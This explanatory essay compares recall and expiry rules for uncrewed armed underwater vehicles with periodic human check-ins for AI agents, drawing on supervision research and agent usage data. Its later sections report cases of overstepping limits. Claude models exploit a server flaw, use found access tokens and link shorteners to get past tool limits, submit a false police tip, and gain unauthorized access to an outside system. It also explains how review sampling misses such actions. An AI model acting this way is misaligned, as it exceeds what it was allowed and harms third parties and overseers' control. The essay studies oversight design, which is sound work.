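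A navy can name a second ship or a shore headquarters to take over if the controlling ship is lost. The successor needs its own key and the serial number of the last order, or the vehicle may reject a genuine recall as an old one. Each extra key also increases the risk that an enemy will steal one. It seems sensible to let the successor recall the vehicle or lock its weapon at once, but to require a second headquarters to confirm any new permission to fire, so that losing the ship makes the vehicles less useful but not more dangerous.

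The controlling ship may also have several vehicles at sea. Their permissions should last long enough to cover a short handover, which is a better reason for a 24-hour limit than bad weather alone.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot.

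The most relevant rule for a vehicle out of contact is that a weapon system must complete an engagement within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A submerged vehicle can't get operator input while it is out of contact, so it must terminate the engagement. The rule works only if someone has turned the commander's intentions into limits the software can check, such as an expiry time and a boundary.

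The rule on lost communications comes from the 2012 directive, which the 2023 version replaced. In 2012, the Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorized human operator had not already selected, if communications failed. The matching paragraph in the 2023 policy section does not repeat this requirement. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons, choosing and attacking targets without further human action.

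An XLUUV designed to choose its own targets when its link fails would have such a mode. It would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless another exemption applied. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against other equipment, for instance by intercepting an incoming torpedo. The operator must be able to step in and stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. Nobody can do that during a communications gap, so the exemption is hard to apply to a vehicle on its own.

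The directive also requires protection against tampering and interference by unauthorized people, including forged orders. It does not apply to mines, or to munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by wire. The Mk 48 can use wire guidance, but the exclusion for manual guidance would not seem to apply if software aboard an XLUUV, rather than an operator, steers the torpedo.

These rules may already be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording may have been replaced. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the update could bring a major change in policy.

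The US revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although the Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither arrangement is possible for a submerged vehicle between check-in windows unless a gateway keeps it in contact, because a human can otherwise review only what the vehicle has already done.

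### The 1907 rules on torpedoes and mines

Navies faced an older version of this problem with torpedoes and mines, which nobody could call back. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 requires torpedoes to become harmless after missing their target, and anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

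Lawyers apply the torpedo rule to modern homing torpedoes, whether a crewed submarine or an XLUUV fires them. The US Navy's legal handbook for commanders says that Navy torpedoes sink and become harmless at the end of their run. The mine rules are narrower because they mention only mines that explode on contact, and many modern mines react to a ship's sound or magnetic field. The San Remo Manual, which legal and naval experts published in 1994, applies the same principles to mines in general, but the manual is an influential text rather than a treaty.

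Neither text was written for a vehicle that carries weapons and comes back, so lawyers have to classify the vehicle by what it does. An XLUUV that fires a torpedo and returns is more like a submarine, though without a crew it can't be a warship. A one-way vehicle that steers itself into a ship works like a torpedo. One that waits on the seabed with a warhead until a ship passes is hard to distinguish from a mine.

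The one-hour rule is a poor model for a limit on the gap between check-ins, because it deals with mines that drift with the current. An anchored mine can lawfully stay armed for months without any contact, as long as it stays where it was laid and the navy takes precautions for peaceful shipping. The 1907 rules require the weapon to become harmless once it leaves the conditions its user planned for.

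This is a good argument for permanently locking an armed vehicle's weapon if the vehicle leaves its area, floods, or drifts without power. RAND preferred that a failed covert vehicle sink, but a live torpedo that sinks with it must not remain a danger on the seabed. If the vehicle floats, fishermen may find it, as they did in Indonesia and the Philippines. The weapon should be safe before anyone tries to lift it out of the water.

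### Is judgment exercised hours earlier enough?

People who consider windows and limits adequate point out that submarine captains have long attacked on orders hours or days old, and that a homing torpedo steers itself after launch. They argue that a commander who permits attacks on one class of warship, inside one area, until 18:00, has made a specific decision and can be held responsible for it. The American directive also calls for "appropriate" judgment, which could include judgment before the mission as well as during it.

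A crewed submarine has a captain who can judge the situation on the spot. U-2336 had lost touch with headquarters, but its captain could still have recognized a hospital ship or a crew taking to the lifeboats. An XLUUV has nobody aboard to do this. The law of naval warfare, as the San Remo Manual states it, requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. While an XLUUV is out of contact, only its software can detect this, and only if its designers foresaw the situation.

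In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits on the types of target that autonomous weapons attack, the duration and area of their use, and the situations in which armed forces use them. A surfacing plan can include all of these limits. The committee also recommended human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation, which isn't possible while a vehicle is out of contact.

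The disagreement depends largely on what could change the commander's mind after the window closes. In a closed military area with no other traffic, against a type of warship that the vehicle recognizes reliably, the main thing that could change is the political situation. A short expiry time limits that risk, so the first position is reasonable there. In a strait where a new merchant ship arrives every few hours, the traffic may be different from what the commander saw when approving the attack, and the limits do not solve that problem.

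The second position is also stronger just before a war or near its end, when permission to fire can be withdrawn overnight and one wrong shot could start or restart the fighting. A navy that can't stay in contact with the vehicle at such a time should keep the weapon locked until a new order arrives, and accept that some targets will escape.

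## Periodic check-ins for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run programs, open websites and send messages without a person carrying out each step. Some agents work for hours between human reviews, much as a glider does between surfacings. Robotics researchers studied this arrangement long before such agents existed, to learn how many robots one person could supervise.

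### Neglect time

A robot's performance usually declines after its user stops paying attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as how long that performance takes to fall below a minimum acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that travels in a chosen direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. A higher density of obstacles shortens its neglect time, but a larger area with the same density does not.

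Neglect time also depends on the user. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, people often stepped in before the robot had detected a problem, for instance when they saw it heading for a dead end. People who distrust a robot step in even sooner. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more capable. A glider benefits from this because, at half a knot, it takes hours to get into most kinds of trouble.

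The number of machines one person can supervise follows from neglect time and interaction time, which is how long the person must spend on a machine to get it working acceptably again:

number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a glider works acceptably for 330 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of a pilot's attention, the pilot can look after 330/15 + 1 = 23 gliders. This leaves no slack, because 23 sessions of 15 minutes fill the whole 345-minute cycle. If two gliders surface together, one has to wait.

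Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that estimates for uncrewed aircraft must include waiting, which could itself cause a failure. An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not yet noticed that it needs help. A set of course slides from MIT, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, also counts the time the operator takes to understand and solve the problem, but interaction time already covers that. The corrected formula adds the other waits:

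number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each glider also waits 15 minutes, the pilot can look after 330/30 + 1 = 12.

In a simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that accounting for the time aircraft spend waiting for their operator cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. The number fell by 36 percent even with a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions. A person who receives an alert still has to work out what has been going on.

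The formula is a rough guide even with this correction. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the user has more to remember. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) present a model that they found more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, describes ways to measure directly how many robots a user can handle. One is to give the user more robots than anyone could handle and count, at regular intervals, how many are working acceptably. A manager could run the same test with AI agents.

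### How much work agents can do alone

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

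A 27-hour horizon is not the same as a 27-hour neglect time, because the agent may finish much sooner than a person would, and few supervisors would accept failure in half of all tasks. The table shows the effect of stricter standards, assuming a constant failure rate per hour of work. Its last column also assumes that the agent works ten times as fast as a person.

| Share of tasks completed | Length of task for a person | Running time of the agent |
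|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| 95% | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | about 2 minutes |

The real relationship is surely less tidy, but the standard of reliability clearly matters as much as the headline figure, which is itself uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but an error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The true value of a 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

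Agents are also weaker where success depends on judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Results from everyday work are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own researchers, estimates that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Agents therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Success varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

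In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may choose differently as the models improve. But Naam is right to prefer workplace data for deciding how often to review an agent, because that decision requires knowing the agent's success rate on the work at hand.

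Even a report of success needs checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents need close supervision because work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A pilot faces a similar problem when a glider that has lost a wing reports a normal battery voltage.

### How people supervise them

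OpenAI's researchers already supervise more agents than they could follow closely. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of them sometimes had at least four agents running at once, and over 10 percent had at least 16, according to a Russian article on the company's report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent all eight hours of a workday reviewing would have ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

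Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. One turn in 1,000 lasted more than 25 minutes in early October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. These figures are almost a year old, and long runs have probably become more common since.

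By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch this off, and they do so more often as they gain experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. The company acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32 percent) and to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). These interruptions are good evidence that people were following the work, but weaker evidence that they would have noticed a harmful action among hundreds of ordinary ones.

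### Mistakes that came to light months later

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

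On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but they called the delay unacceptable. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms.

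Another incident, in January 2026, went unnoticed for longer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the incident, and that staff found the transcripts in August while assembling records for METR.

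Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, reviewing them would have taken one person more than 75 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful test of the method, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar kinds of incident Claude would miss.

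The January transcripts existed for months before anyone at Anthropic recognized what they contained. A deadline for reviewing them might have shortened that delay, but faster communication with the model would not have.

### Rules worth borrowing from underwater vehicles

An agent should not be able to run indefinitely while its user is away. Its operator can set a maximum number of actions and a maximum time between check-ins, for example 200 actions or 15 minutes, whichever comes first. The action limit matters because agents work at different speeds. An agent that spends ten minutes waiting for a test to finish has done little that needs review, while a fast one may have changed dozens of files in that time.

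If an agent asks for approval and nobody answers, it should usually stop. Stopping is easier to justify for an agent than for a glider, because a stopped agent mostly wastes time. When a task is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a customer database or controlling equipment, the operator should choose safe stopping points in advance, and the agent should continue only to the next one.

Access to a website or database can expire unless a person renews it, just as a Seaglider stops diving unless its pilot raises the dive limit. Approving every renewal automatically defeats the purpose if nobody is watching. The expiry also has to be enforced at the point where the agent gets access. In one of the October cases, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's map sent to every visitor's browser. It used them to query the map's server directly,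 so revoking the agent's own password would not have cut off its access.

Someone should read a record of what the agent did, not only the agent's summary of its work, and the agent should not be able to edit that record. Reviewers who can't read everything can take a random sample, which is a good way to find repeated mistakes but often misses isolated ones. Suppose agents complete 10,000 sessions and a reviewer reads 200. If the agents make a certain mistake in 1 percent of sessions, the reviewer has about an 87 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A mistake that occurs in a single session has only a 2 percent chance of being in the sample. The false police tip was closer to an isolated mistake, so an operator would need a targeted search to find it, such as a search of every form that an agent submitted.

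### Why an hour means more for an agent

An interval between check-ins that is cautious for an underwater glider can be very long for a software agent. A glider moves about 5 kilometers in a 330-minute dive, and mostly sinks and rises. In the same time, an agent that takes an action every two seconds would take 9,900 actions, any of which could change what it does next.

Most of those actions do no lasting harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the fast agent would still take about seven irreversible actions in half an hour, or one every four minutes. The estimate comes from Claude's classification of almost a million actions across many kinds of use, so a particular agent's rate could be far higher or lower.

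A person can usually stop a software agent at any moment, however. A glider's pilot has to wait for the vehicle to surface because of the seawater, but an agent's user can choose the time between check-ins and interrupt sooner. A stop command can't undo an email the agent has already sent, and it may not reach other agents that the first one has started.

The reviewer's attention is the scarce resource. In the interval rule for surfacing, each check-in would use a few minutes of that attention instead of energy and exposure. More bandwidth makes a dock very valuable to an underwater vehicle, but it does little for a reviewer who already has more transcripts than anyone can read. A clear display of what has changed since the last review would help more, especially because Cummings and Mitchell's operators lost most of their time to poor awareness of the situation.

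### Fixed reviews or checks triggered by risk

An operator can review an agent at fixed intervals, or have it stop for approval before a risky action. The table compares the reviewer's workload for an agent that acts every two seconds. We assume that 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, that each approval takes 30 seconds, and that reviewing half an hour of work takes five minutes. The last column uses the supervision formula without waiting time.

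| Rule | Attention per half-hour of agent work | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 7.5 hours | 1 |
| Review every half-hour | 5 minutes | 7 |
| Approve irreversible actions only | 3.6 minutes | 9 |
| Approve irreversible actions and review every half-hour | 8.6 minutes | 4 |

Approving every action is impractical at this speed. It would also slow the agent by a factor of 16, and a person who has just approved 300 harmless actions is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Anthropic argues that laws should not require such approval, because it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in the answer because it sells the agents, but its usage data support its argument. People were involved in some form in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, where the number of steps makes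 approval harder.

A half-hourly review comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. If harmful actions occur at random moments, they are 15 minutes old on average when the reviewer starts reading. That delay is acceptable when an agent edits a copy of some code and the reviewer can discard the changes. But a reviewer has to approve payments, messages to outsiders and record deletions before the agent carries them out.

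Risk triggers work only if something recognizes the risk. If the software misses one irreversible action in ten, an unapproved one gets through about every 42 minutes, or roughly 12 times in an eight-hour run. Triggers that depend on the agent's own understanding are the least reliable. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In the January incident, the model's instructions described its targets as simulated, so a rule to stop before attacking a real system might not have helped.

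The operator can strengthen a trigger by building it into the tool, so that the browser blocks every form until a person approves it. This catches harmful forms that the agent wrongly considers harmless, but it also delays many harmless ones.

Questions from the agent are a useful additional trigger for check-ins. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped itself, 11 percent were to seek approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, so an operator should not lengthen the fixed interval between check-ins because of them.

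For most work with real consequences, the best arrangement seems to be approval for irreversible actions, plus a fixed review to catch whatever the triggers missed. In the example, this limits one person to four agents, or two if waiting takes as long as the attention. By the same formula, someone who runs 16 agents for half an hour at a time has two minutes for each, less than the approvals alone would take.
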